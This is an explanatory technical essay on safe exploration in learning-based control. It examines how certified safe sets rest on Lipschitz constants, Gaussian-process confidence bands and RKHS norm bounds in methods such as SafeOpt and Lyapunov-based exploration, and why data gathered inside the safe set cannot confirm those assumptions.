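# Safe exploration as a test of the model it relies on

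## Certified safe sets and the question of testing the model behind them

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learning system gather experience in the real world without causing a single failure. It belongs partly to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, and partly to control engineering, which supplies most of the mathematics. Trial and error normally involves failures. A program learning a video game can lose ten thousand times and start again, but a drone learning to fly close to the ground could destroy its only airframe in one crash.

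Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, call systems safety-critical when certain failure states are unacceptable. A collision, for example, can injure someone or end the learning by wrecking the machine. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that if a crash only spoils a run, a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for bolder exploration. But where a crash destroys the robot, or where each experiment is a patient's treatment, the system must avoid failure from the first experiment. Engineers then have no tuning phase in which to discover that they chose the wrong parameters.

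Letting an agent fail in a simulator is often the right choice. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) note in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that safe exploration is unnecessary with a faithful simulator or a very large dataset. But perfect simulators rarely exist for robots and self-driving cars, and small differences between simulated and real conditions can disrupt a policy that worked well in training, so some of the learning has to happen on the real machine.

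### The exploration loop

Methods for safe exploration differ in their mathematics but share one loop. The engineers supply a safe seed, a set of points (states, actions or controller settings) they assume are safe before any exploration. The method uses the seed, the data and some assumptions about the environment to derive safety certificates for further points. A safety certificate is an argument or computation that shows a point is safe. The points with certificates make up the certified safe set. The method picks a point in this set where its predictions are still uncertain, runs the experiment there and updates its model with the result. As uncertainty falls, the method can certify more points, so the set grows and the loop repeats.

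Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, ran this loop on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. They started from one controller setting they assumed was safe and measured how well it performed and how close it came to breaking the constraints. They used those measurements to compute which other settings were safe with high probability. After 20 rounds, the certified safe set had grown, the best setting found in it controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and no experiment had violated a constraint.

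Yang and colleagues stress that the safe set and the model depend closely on each other. A larger set yields data from a wider area, the data make the model more precise, and a more precise model justifies a larger set, given some assumption of continuity that lets data from inside the boundary inform predictions outside it. But data come only from inside the set, and the model determines the set's boundary, so the assumptions a sceptic would most want to test also determine which tests take place.

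### Where certificates come from

The simplest certificates use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If f has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two settings x and x′ differ by at most L times the distance between them. So if a measurement at x gives y, the value at any setting a distance d away is at least y − L·d. If this lower bound is above the safety threshold, that setting is certified as safe.

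Many methods use a Gaussian process (GP) instead, or as well. A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, engineers choose a formula, called the kernel, to express their guess about how strongly the function's values at any two settings are correlated. After some measurements, the GP gives a mean μ(x) at every setting x, which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measured settings and larger away from them. The confidence band runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The factor β must be large enough that the band contains the true function at all settings simultaneously with a stated probability, say 99%. A setting is then safe, with that probability, if the band's lower edge is above the threshold.

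Choosing β requires another assumption. The standard proofs compute β from the noise in the readings and an RKHS norm bound, an assumed upper limit on the function's complexity as measured by the kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that belongs to a given kernel.) Tokmak and colleagues call a tight bound of this type notoriously difficult to obtain, and add that the Lipschitz constant is typically unknown as well. Their pendulum method needs neither number, but it assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from the same distribution as the functions their computer generates. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on that modelling choice.

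The assumptions and the data together define an uncertainty set, which contains every model of the environment consistent with both. For a Lipschitz method, this is every function that obeys the slope limit and fits the readings. Yang and colleagues, who study dynamical systems, assign a set of possible next states to each state and action, and call the model well-calibrated if the true next state always lies in that set. The opposite case is misspecification, where the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set.

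### Narrowing the set and testing the set

Exploration shrinks the uncertainty set. It is tempting to read the shrinking as growing evidence that the model is right, but these are separate matters, and the GP formulas show it rather starkly. The variance at a setting x after some measurements is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and the measured settings, K holds the kernel's values among the measured settings, I is the identity matrix and s² is the noise variance. The readings themselves appear nowhere in it. Suppose the GP starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the kernel gives two settings a correlation of 0.8. An exact reading at one of them cuts the standard deviation at the other from 1 to 0.6. It does so if the reading is 1, and it does so if the reading is −3, a value three standard deviations out that ought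 to raise some doubt about the model. The prediction moves (to 0.8 or to −2.4), but the band narrows by exactly as much in either case. Only if the engineers refit the kernel's parameters along the way do the readings influence the width.

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the GP's uncertainty in a two-dimensional test problem fell from 0.177 to 0.052 while the certified safe set grew by about 27.7%, without a safety violation. With a fixed kernel, the fall in uncertainty reflects where the method took measurements, not whether the model's predictions were accurate. The absence of violations is better evidence about the model, since a bad model might have led to one, but it covers only points the model had already classified as safe.

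Statisticians have argued about the same distinction for decades. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) object to the view that data analysis ends once the probabilities of the candidate models are up to date, because updating divides belief among the candidates and does not reveal what is wrong with all of them. In their example, they had fitted a model of American voting in which income affected the vote equally strongly in every state. More updating could not have corrected this error, because the model had only one number for the effect of income. They found the error by plotting the fitted curves against the survey averages, and a richer model then showed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

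Gelman and Shalizi had survey data from both states, but a safe learner is like a pollster who may phone only the states that the model has already cleared. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) study model-chosen experiments in general, not safety in particular. They note that such methods use the model both to select data and to interpret them, so misspecification harms both steps. They also prove an upper limit on the resulting prediction error. The limit grows with the largest ratio between how often a setting occurs in later use and how often it occurs in the training data, and the proof requires every candidate setting to have some chance of selection. Safe exploration breaks that condition by design. Outside the certified safe set, the chance of selection is zero and the ratio has no finite value, so the theorem does not limit the error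 there.

### One dial, worked by hand

Suppose a machine has a single dial, x, and a measured quantity, f(x), that must not fall below 0. The engineers assume a Lipschitz constant of 2, and at the safe seed, x = 0, they read exactly 1. Under that assumption, f falls by at most 2 per unit of x, so f(x) is at least 1 − 2x, which stays at or above 0 up to x = 0.5. The rule therefore certifies every setting from 0 to 0.5.

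Now suppose the true function equals 1 up to x = 0.4 and then falls with slope 12. It crosses 0 at about x = 0.483, and f(0.5) = 1 − 12 × 0.1 = −0.2. The settings between 0.483 and 0.5 are certified but unsafe.

Cautious measuring does not help much. Readings at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all return 1, so the slope between any two of them is 0, which is within the limit of 2. Each reading also makes matters worse by extending the certified safe set. The reading at 0.2 moves the set's edge to 0.7, and the reading at 0.4 moves it to 0.9, where the true value is −5.

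The safe settings that would expose the error lie between 0.4 and 0.483. At 0.45 the reading is 0.4, which is 0.6 lower than the reading at 0.4. That drop over a distance of 0.05 gives a slope of 12, which refutes the assumed constant without harming anything. But the learner needs the reading at 0.4 to make this comparison. Between the seed and 0.45, the average slope is only 1.33, which is consistent with the assumed constant. If the learner has only the seed for comparison, a contradiction appears only beyond x = 0.48, which leaves a safe window about 0.003 wide. Measurement noise narrows such windows further. If each reading may be off by 0.2, two readings can differ by 0.4 through error alone, so even a learner that has measured at 0.4 sees no contradiction before 0.44.

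The learner also has no reason to look there. A common rule is to measure at the certified setting with the greatest uncertainty. After the seed reading, the possible values at x run from 1 − 2x to 1 + 2x, a range that is widest at the edge of the certified safe set. So the learner turns the dial to 0.5 and gets −0.2. This reading is the accident, and it is also the first observation to contradict the assumption, since a drop of 1.2 over a distance of 0.5 means a slope of 2.4.

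That outcome depends partly on the numbers, but one part of it is general. If readings are exact, an unsafe value at a certified setting always refutes the Lipschitz constant, because a function that obeyed the constant could not have fallen so far. Bunin and François (2016) apply the same rule to industrial experiments in *Lipschitz Constants in Experimental Optimization*, and accordingly treat a broken constraint as strong evidence that the estimated constant was poor. On some of their simulated test problems, the estimates permitted violations, occasionally large ones. Because large violations rarely persisted, they infer that checks against the data eventually improved the poor initial estimates. This delay may be acceptable for a plant that can discard a spoiled batch.

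The opposite mistake is easy to make on the same dial. Fiedler and colleagues use a version of the rule that allows for noise. If readings may be wrong by up to E, the rule subtracts E from the reading before subtracting the slope term. Suppose the engineers set E = 1 although the instrument is exact. The condition becomes 1 − 1 − 2x ≥ 0, which holds only at x = 0, so the certified radius is zero and exploration never starts. This happens even if the true function equals 1 at every setting and nothing on the dial is dangerous. The learner can repeat the measurement at 0, but it will read 1 every time. An exact reading is compatible with an allowance of 1, so the measurements never show that E is too large.

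### Two directions of error

A model is over-permissive if it certifies something unsafe as safe, like the constant of 2 on a function with a slope of 12, and over-restrictive if it fails to certify something safe, like the needless noise allowance. Fisac and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for designers: generous bounds on model error shrink the safe set and restrict learning, but bounds that fail to cover the true behaviour invalidate the guarantee.

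If a certificate requires safety under every model in the uncertainty set, an over-permissive model must be misspecified, because otherwise the true environment would be one of the models checked. An over-restrictive model's uncertainty set can contain the truth, but it also contains functions that turn dangerous right next to the seed, and no permitted measurement can rule them out. Misspecification can also be harmless. If the function on the dial had risen with slope 12 instead of falling, the constant of 2 would have been just as false, but every certificate would still have been sound.

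Data can refute a model's assumptions but cannot prove them. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, consider all the functions that respect an assumed slope limit and pass within the assumed noise of every reading. If no such function exists, the data have refuted the assumptions. If some exist, later data may still refute the assumptions. Here Milanese and Novara cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a theory but never establish it. A slope limit can't be proved from readings because the function could drop steeply between any two measured settings, however close together, without any reading showing it. Bunin and François likewise find no way to prove such a bound for an experimental function in general. They recommend checking every pair of readings against the bound and raising it whenever a pair fails.

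Estimating the constant from data does not solve this problem. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the steepest slope between any two samples, after a correction for noise. On the dial, with readings up to 0.4, the estimate would be 0. With exact readings it can never exceed the true constant, so any error is on the permissive side. The paper proves that the estimate is close to the truth with high probability, given enough data, but guarantees of that type require samples that represent the whole region of interest. Fiedler and colleagues object that, under hard safety requirements, the measurements used for the estimate already have to be safe. The RKHS norm poses a similar difficulty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites the observation that the norm of a function fitted to data underestimates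 the norm of the true function.

Support for a bound therefore has to come largely from outside the loop. Sometimes it comes from physics. In Bunin and François's example of a reactor inside a heating jacket, heat losses ensure that a one-degree change in the jacket's temperature changes the reactor's by less than one degree, so a slope limit of 1 is reasonable before anyone runs an experiment. For many systems, no such physical argument is available, and the engineers have to pick a number. Any method of safe exploration therefore raises three questions: what its certificate assumes, which observation would contradict that assumption, and whether the learner can make that observation safely.

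## SafeOpt: safe optimization with a Gaussian process

SafeOpt is the usual starting point for safe exploration with Gaussian processes. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and stated exactly what its safety guarantee assumes. They designed it for problems such as spinal cord therapy, in which implanted electrodes stimulate an injured patient's muscles. Physicians want the stimulation pattern that works best, but they can't try every pattern because bad ones can be painful.

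The task is to find the setting x with the highest value of an unknown function f. An experiment at x returns f(x) plus noise, and no experiment may be run where f(x) is below a threshold h. In the original algorithm, f measures both performance and safety. Later variants use separate safety functions but certify settings as safe in much the same way.

### One round of the algorithm

Each round starts with the GP's confidence band, μ(x) ± βσ(x). At each setting, SafeOpt intersects the new interval with the intervals from all earlier rounds, so an interval can shrink but never widen. The resulting interval runs from l(x) to u(x). For settings in the safe seed, l(x) starts at h because the engineers have already judged them safe.

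The certified safe set S then takes in every setting x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two settings. The rule is the one from the dial in the first section, except that l(x) replaces the exact reading.

Next, SafeOpt looks for potential expanders, the certified settings where an experiment might enlarge the set. A certified x is a potential expander if some x′ outside S satisfies

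u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This test is the previous one with the upper end of the interval in place of the lower. It finds the settings where a very good result would certify a new setting. The potential maximizers are the certified settings that might still be the best, meaning those where u(x) is at least the largest l in S. SafeOpt runs its next experiment at the potential expander or maximizer with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x).

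Suppose a dial has L = 2 and h = 0, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.0 at setting 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.85 at setting 0.4. The lower ends certify every setting up to 0.65. If the true value at 0.4 were 0.85, it would certify settings up to 0.825, so 0.4 is a potential expander. It can't be the best setting, because its upper end of 0.85 is below the lower end of 0.9 at 0.2. SafeOpt still chooses 0.4 over 0.2 because its interval is 3.5 times as wide.

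Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. Starting from one user's top mark for Return of the Jedi, it recommended The Empire Strikes Back, Stargate, Star Wars and Heavy Metal, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from a standard algorithm with no safety rule was a film the user had rated below it.

### The guarantee and its conditions

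No safe algorithm can be sure of finding the best setting overall, because that setting may lie beyond an unsafe gap that no series of certified steps can cross. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best reachable setting. To define which settings are reachable, they start from the seed, assume that experiments reveal f there to within an error of ε, add every setting that the Lipschitz constant then certifies as safe, and repeat with the enlarged set until there are no more to add.

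Their theorem has six conditions. The set of possible settings is finite. The seed contains at least one setting, and f is at least h at every setting in it. The function f obeys the Lipschitz constant L that the engineers supply. Its RKHS norm, measured with the same kernel that the GP uses, is at most B. The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and it never exceeds a known size. Finally, SafeOpt computes β in round t as

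β = √(2B² + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and γ is the largest amount of information that t readings could carry about the function under the chosen kernel. (The paper itself uses β for the square of this factor and B for a limit on the squared norm.)

Under these conditions, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every experiment takes place at a setting where f is at least h. And from some round onwards, the certified setting with the highest lower end is within ε of the best reachable value. That round is the first t for which

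t/(β²γ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of settings that exact knowledge of f would bring within reach, and C depends only on the noise variance. So a wider band delays the result, as does a demand for more accuracy.

The probability here comes from the noise alone, since f is fixed. If δ is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1% for each function that meets the conditions. A 1% limit on the average over functions would allow the chance to be much higher for some of them.

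The formula for β is safe but hardly usable. In round 10, with δ = 0.01 and γ as low as 1, it gives a β of about 314, and a band of 314 standard deviations each way would certify next to nothing. Later mathematics improved on this a great deal. Fiedler and colleagues quote a result that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the size of the noise and γ now refers to the readings taken before the current round. The constants are small, but B enters directly. If the norm of f is 10, this formula never gives a β below 10, however quiet the instrument is.

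### The RKHS norm

The functions that belong to a kernel k are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different settings, together with the limits of such sums. For a function f = α₁k(·, x₁) + … + αₙk(·, xₙ), the squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm is large when a function takes very different values at settings that are highly correlated under the kernel. For example, suppose the kernel gives every setting a variance of 1 and gives two settings a correlation of c, and suppose f is 1 at the first of these and −1 at the second. The smallest norm f can have is √(2/(1 − c)), which is about 1.4 if the two settings are uncorrelated (c = 0), 2 if c is 0.5, and 10 if c is 0.98.

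This also explains why data can raise an estimate of the norm but can't set an upper limit on it. Let y be a list of exact readings and K the matrix of kernel values among the measured settings. Every function that passes through the readings has a norm of at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y), and further readings either raise this lower bound or leave it unchanged. The readings give no upper bound because any function that fits them can be added to a second function that is zero at every measured setting. The sum fits the readings just as well, and its norm can be arbitrarily large.

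Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns practical knowledge of a system into an upper bound. Numerical methods based on these descriptions generally yield only lower bounds, and even those require exact function values, which real experiments don't provide. A short follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), concludes that established engineering knowledge can't currently provide a reliable bound.

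Sui and colleagues point out that every function on a finite set of settings has a finite norm under any of a broad class of kernels called universal. Assuming a finite norm is therefore safe in that case, but it doesn't help much in choosing a bound on the norm, and all the risk lies in that choice.

### Fixed values of β

Engineers have mostly avoided the problem by picking a constant β. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause set β to 2 when tuning the controller of a small quadrotor drone. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified a setting whenever the lower end of its own interval was above the threshold. Other groups have set β to 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation before theirs replaced the proven formula with a heuristic of this kind and so lost the guarantee.

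The value 2 comes from the normal distribution, which places about 95% of its probability within two standard deviations of the mean. That 95% applies to a single setting and treats f as a random draw from the GP, but SafeOpt requires a band that contains one fixed function at every setting and in every round.

An example with a single reading shows how much the certified set depends on β. The example uses the squared exponential kernel, in which the correlation between two settings is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in length scales (the length scale is the kernel's parameter for how quickly correlation fades with distance). The seed returns exactly 1, the threshold is 0, and the algorithm certifies settings from the band alone, as on the quadrotor. The certified set then extends √(ln(1 + 1/β²)) length scales from the seed, which is 0.47 for β = 2 and 0.10 for β = 10. At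 a distance of 0.47, a function with norm 10 that passes through the seed reading can be as low as −3.6.

Fiedler and colleagues tested in simulation whether real functions behave that badly. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, gave the GP the correct kernel and noise variance, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it did not in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

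The standard deviation of that figure was 3,882. Because the counts can only lie between 0 and 10,000, such a large spread means that the band missed some functions most of the time and others hardly ever. The 100 readings in each data set came from all over the interval, so limited exploration was not the cause either.

The function can leave the band without causing a safety violation, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made part of the interval unsafe, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. Because that constant was correct, any violation had to result from the function leaving the band. They compared β = 2 with values computed from a proven formula, using a permitted failure rate of 1% and an assumed norm that was too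 low, correct or too high.

| Choice of β | Runs that never start | Runs with a violation (average over functions) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| From a norm of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| From a norm of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| From a norm of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

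Final performance is the value at the setting that the GP predicts to be best, on a scale where the threshold is 0% and the true maximum is 100%.

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the constraint with β = 2, none did with the true norm, and 1,338 did with an assumed norm of 2.5. Fiedler and colleagues picked this function because it showed many violations, so 28.62% doesn't represent the typical risk of β = 2. The choice is still fair, because the theorem covers every function that meets its conditions. One function with a failure rate of 13% is therefore enough to show that the 1% limit no longer holds with an assumed norm of 2.5. The average failure rate for that norm, 0.859%, is below the limit only because most of the functions were easy.

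The averages also help explain why β = 2 has a good reputation. If 3.95% of runs include a violation, a laboratory that tunes ten machines has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. It would also see good performance, since the two unsafe choices of β score highest in the last column.

With the true norm, none of a million runs violated the safety constraint, although up to 1% were permitted to. But almost a third of the runs never started exploring. Even a correct bound on the norm makes the model over-restrictive, and a cautious overestimate makes it much more so. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, as used in practice, produce cautious behaviour but don't enforce hard constraints. Their alternative, LoSBO, does not use the GP in its safety rule.

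### Why safe data do not settle the matter

If the engineers fit β or the kernel to the data as they arrive, the trials used for tuning would themselves have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues raise the same objection to estimating a Lipschitz constant. Finding β by trial and error also makes SafeOpt a different procedure from the one in the theorem.

A harder problem is that the data come only from inside the certified safe set, and such data can't establish the norm bound B. Functions in the space of a universal kernel, such as the squared exponential, can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. So for any finite set of noisy readings inside the safe set, some function with a finite norm agrees with all of them to within the noise and drops below the threshold just outside. Only B rules out such functions, however many readings are taken inside the set.

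Fitting the kernel can even make things worse. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2024) describes the most common method, which is to choose the parameters that make the observed readings most probable. On the dial from the first section, the function was flat up to 0.4 and then fell steeply. Four readings of 1 in the flat part are most probable under a very long length scale. In the example with a single seed reading, the certified distance was 0.47 length scales for β = 2, so it doubles when the length scale doubles. The fit would therefore extend the certified set fastest when the learner had seen only the harmless part of the function.

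Fiedler and colleagues also found violations when they computed β from the proven formula but used a GP whose length scale was four times too long. A GP with the wrong type of kernel but the right length scale performed about as well as one with the right kernel, which suggests that a wrong length scale is more dangerous than a wrong kernel type.

Sui and colleagues' experiments don't test this weakness. For their synthetic tests, they drew the functions from the same GP that SafeOpt used, which they say was meant to check the theory where its assumptions hold perfectly. In the spinal cord test, SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe pattern, but they had fitted its kernel beforehand to 351 recorded stimulations of injured rats, rather than learning it during the optimization.

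### Bands that cover a range of kernels

One reply is to stop relying on a single kernel. Capone and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022, which Lübsen and colleagues explain and extend. Instead of one length scale, the engineers supply a probability distribution over length scales. Bayes' rule updates the distribution with the readings, and a sampling program finds a range, from ϑ′ to ϑ″, that contains the true length scale with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then computes σ(x) from the shortest length scale in the range, which gives the most uncertainty away from the data, and multiplies it by a larger factor:

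√(ϑ″/ϑ′) · (β_max + 2‖y‖/s).

Here β_max is the largest β required by any length scale in the range, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. This version is for a single dial; with several, the ratio becomes a product of one ratio per dial. If the band for each length scale fails with probability at most ρ, the combined band holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

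This protects against a moderate error in the length scale, but it can make the band very wide. Suppose the range runs from 0.5 to 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are ten readings of about 1. The first factor is 2 and the term 2‖y‖/s is about 63, so the band extends more than 120 standard deviations each way.

The method also assumes that the function is a random draw from a GP whose kernel belongs to the chosen family, with a length scale drawn from the distribution that the engineers supplied. The stated probability is therefore an average over functions drawn this way, whereas SafeOpt's theorem gives a limit for each function. If the real function is smooth in the safe region and rough beyond it, no single length scale in the family describes it. Readings from the smooth part would then narrow the range around long length scales, and the band would narrow too, even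 though those length scales don't fit the rough part. Lübsen and colleagues mention another robust approach that doesn't assume a random draw but requires a valid upper limit on the RKHS norm.

Lübsen and colleagues extend the method with a simulator. An engineer can run a simulator at any setting, including ones that would wreck the machine, and a GP can use the results if the correlation between simulator and machine is known. The extension treats that correlation as uncertain and builds a band that is valid over a range of correlations. In their example, even a weakly correlated simulator enlarged the set of settings certified as safe. This is a real gain because the simulator provides information from outside the safe set. But the simulator and the machine can be compared only at settings where the machine has run, so their agreement outside the safe set is again an extrapolation.

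### Current practice

Work published in 2026 has changed the algorithms considerably but still relies on much the same conditions. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) study robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. They assume a known bound on the RKHS norm of the safety function. They also note that a properly computed β makes the confidence intervals valid, but say that a large enough fixed value keeps the robot safe in practice.

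Shinde and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated robot that had to cross hazardous terrain, with 425 trajectories per method. An earlier algorithm that ignored the robot's random slips broke the constraint in 49.8% of trajectories, while theirs broke it in 6.82%, or 29 trajectories. They attribute these failures mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters.

Shinde and colleagues also tested a version that reduces β by 1% whenever the robot finds nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45. The share of trajectories that reached the goal rose from 70.35% to 88.47%, and the share with a violation rose to 9.88%. They openly say that this trades safety for progress. In terms of the model, though, the robot lowers its estimate of the danger because it is stuck, without any new evidence about the terrain.

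Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, don't use a GP, so they don't need the RKHS norm. They estimate the safety of a location from a weighted average of nearby readings. The half-width of their interval is Lλ plus a term for noise, where L is the Lipschitz constant and λ is the radius of the averaging. Their theorem holds if L is known, the noise has a known scale and the starting set is safe. They compared their method with a GP algorithm, whose β they fixed at 4.1, on a map of Martian terrain where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The GP algorithm entered one unsafe location and their method entered none. But they kept the parameters from an earlier test on randomly generated maps, where L was 0.08, so the result doesn't establish that 0.08 is a valid limit for Mars.

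Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that the smoothness assumptions in most methods add another critical parameter. Their method avoids this parameter when choosing experiments by using only the GP's predictions to find those that reveal most about the safety of other settings. It still certifies a setting as safe when the GP predicts that it is safe with high probability, so the certificates are only as reliable as the GP.

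### What the readings can reveal

A SafeOpt run does produce some evidence about its own GP. In the earlier example, the interval at one setting ran from 0.5 to 0.85, and the threshold was 0. If the noise is never larger than 0.05 in either direction, a reading of 0.3 means that f is between 0.25 and 0.35 at that setting. The learner has then discovered that f is outside the interval, and has done so safely because f is still well above the threshold.

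Surprisingly high readings pose no danger, but they can still show that the model is wrong. A reading of 1.0 at the same setting means that f is at least 0.95, which is above the band. The same kernel and β determine both edges of the band, so an error at the top is a reason to distrust the bottom. SafeOpt measures where the interval is widest, which helps reveal such errors because the noise there is small compared with the interval's width.

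This protection disappears at the boundary of the certified set. If the algorithm certifies from the band alone, the lower end of the interval there equals the threshold, so any value below the band is a violation. Noise also makes it harder to tell whether a violation has occurred. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a safe setting just above the threshold can return a reading below it and so look unsafe. By the same reasoning, a slightly unsafe setting can return a reading above the threshold.

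The readings can also contradict B directly. If even the smoothest function that passes within the noise limit of every reading has a norm above B, then B or the noise limit is too low. Such a contradiction doesn't show whether the kernel, the norm bound or the noise limit is wrong. A miss by the band could also be the bad luck that δ allows for.

The published SafeOpt algorithm does not check whether its readings are consistent with its model. It intersects each new interval for a setting with the earlier ones, so two intervals that don't overlap would leave an empty set. That can't happen if every interval contains the function's true value, so checking for an empty set could detect a wrong interval without extra measurements, but Sui and colleagues' pseudocode has no step for this. If the intervals do overlap, the lower end stays at its highest value so far, and a setting certified as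 safe remains certified even after a reading below the threshold. Event-triggered safe optimization, a later variant for quadrotors, adds a check for surprising readings.

Data can't reveal that the norm bound B is too large, just as it can't reveal that the noise allowance on the dial is unnecessary. A function with norm 10 also satisfies a bound of 20, so no reading can contradict the larger bound.

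## Exploring inside a Lyapunov region of attraction

SafeOpt treats an experiment as one setting with one measured value. For a moving machine, safety also depends on what happens next. A balancing pendulum leaning at 20 degrees may recover if it is nearly still, but may be impossible to stop from falling if it is swinging outwards. Control engineers handle this with Lyapunov functions. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) built a method of safe exploration on these functions in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*.

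### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A Lyapunov function v assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Total energy is often a good candidate for a mechanical system, such as a marble in a bowl, which loses energy to friction until it lies still at the bottom.

Let f(x, u) be the next state after action u in state x, and let π be the policy, the rule that picks the action. The level set V(c) contains all states where v(x) is at most c. Suppose that

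v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

at every state in V(c) except the resting point. If f is continuous, a system that starts in V(c) then never leaves it and eventually settles at the resting point. The states from which a system returns in this way make up the policy's region of attraction, and V(c) is a part of it.

This replaces a question about the whole future with a test of a single step. But the test requires f, which engineers usually know only roughly. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, warn that a region computed from a model can contain states from which the real system never returns. They estimated the region from experiments instead, for a policy that stayed fixed. The 2017 method also improves the policy as it learns. (Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute a comparable safe set by solving a differential equation.)

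### One round of the method

The engineers supply a rough physical model, a Lyapunov function, several Lipschitz constants and an initial policy that works near the resting point. The safe seed is the set of states where that policy works. A GP learns the difference between the physical model and the real dynamics, under the same kind of RKHS norm bound as SafeOpt.

For each state and action, the GP gives a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u). In the worst case that the confidence band allows, the next value of v is v(μ(x, u)) + L_v·β·σ(x, u), where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. A computer can't check every state, so the method checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point it requires

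v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v·β·σ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ·τ, with L_Δ = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin L_Δ·τ allows for how much the change in v can differ between a grid point and the states around it. The method then finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes, and this V(c) is the certified safe set.

An experiment consists of a certified state x and an action u, which need not be the policy's own action. The method permits an experiment if the worst-case next value of v is at most c, which ensures that the system stays in V(c). Among the permitted experiments, it picks the one where the next value of v is most uncertain, drives the system to x, applies u and records the result. The policy π is the backup that returns the system to the equilibrium. The method then updates the GP and the policy, computes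 a new c and repeats the process.

Each round therefore relies on the GP to determine the region's boundary, rank the experiments, and provide assurance that the policy can bring the system back afterwards. If that assurance is wrong, the mistake appears when the machine is already far from its resting point.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction, as does the state each experiment leads to. After a finite number of measurements, the method has also certified everything it could have certified if it knew the next value of v to within ε at every state-action pair it could safely try. The proof assumes the learner can begin an experiment at any certified state. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this requires a simulator that can start anywhere,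 and so doesn't apply to ordinary online learning.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The motor had limited torque, so the rod was bound to fall if it tilted beyond a certain angle. The physical model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

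The initial policy, which was optimal for the wrong model, pushed too weakly and kept the rod up only within a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true region of attraction. The new policy also controlled the pendulum far better, and the rod never fell during learning.

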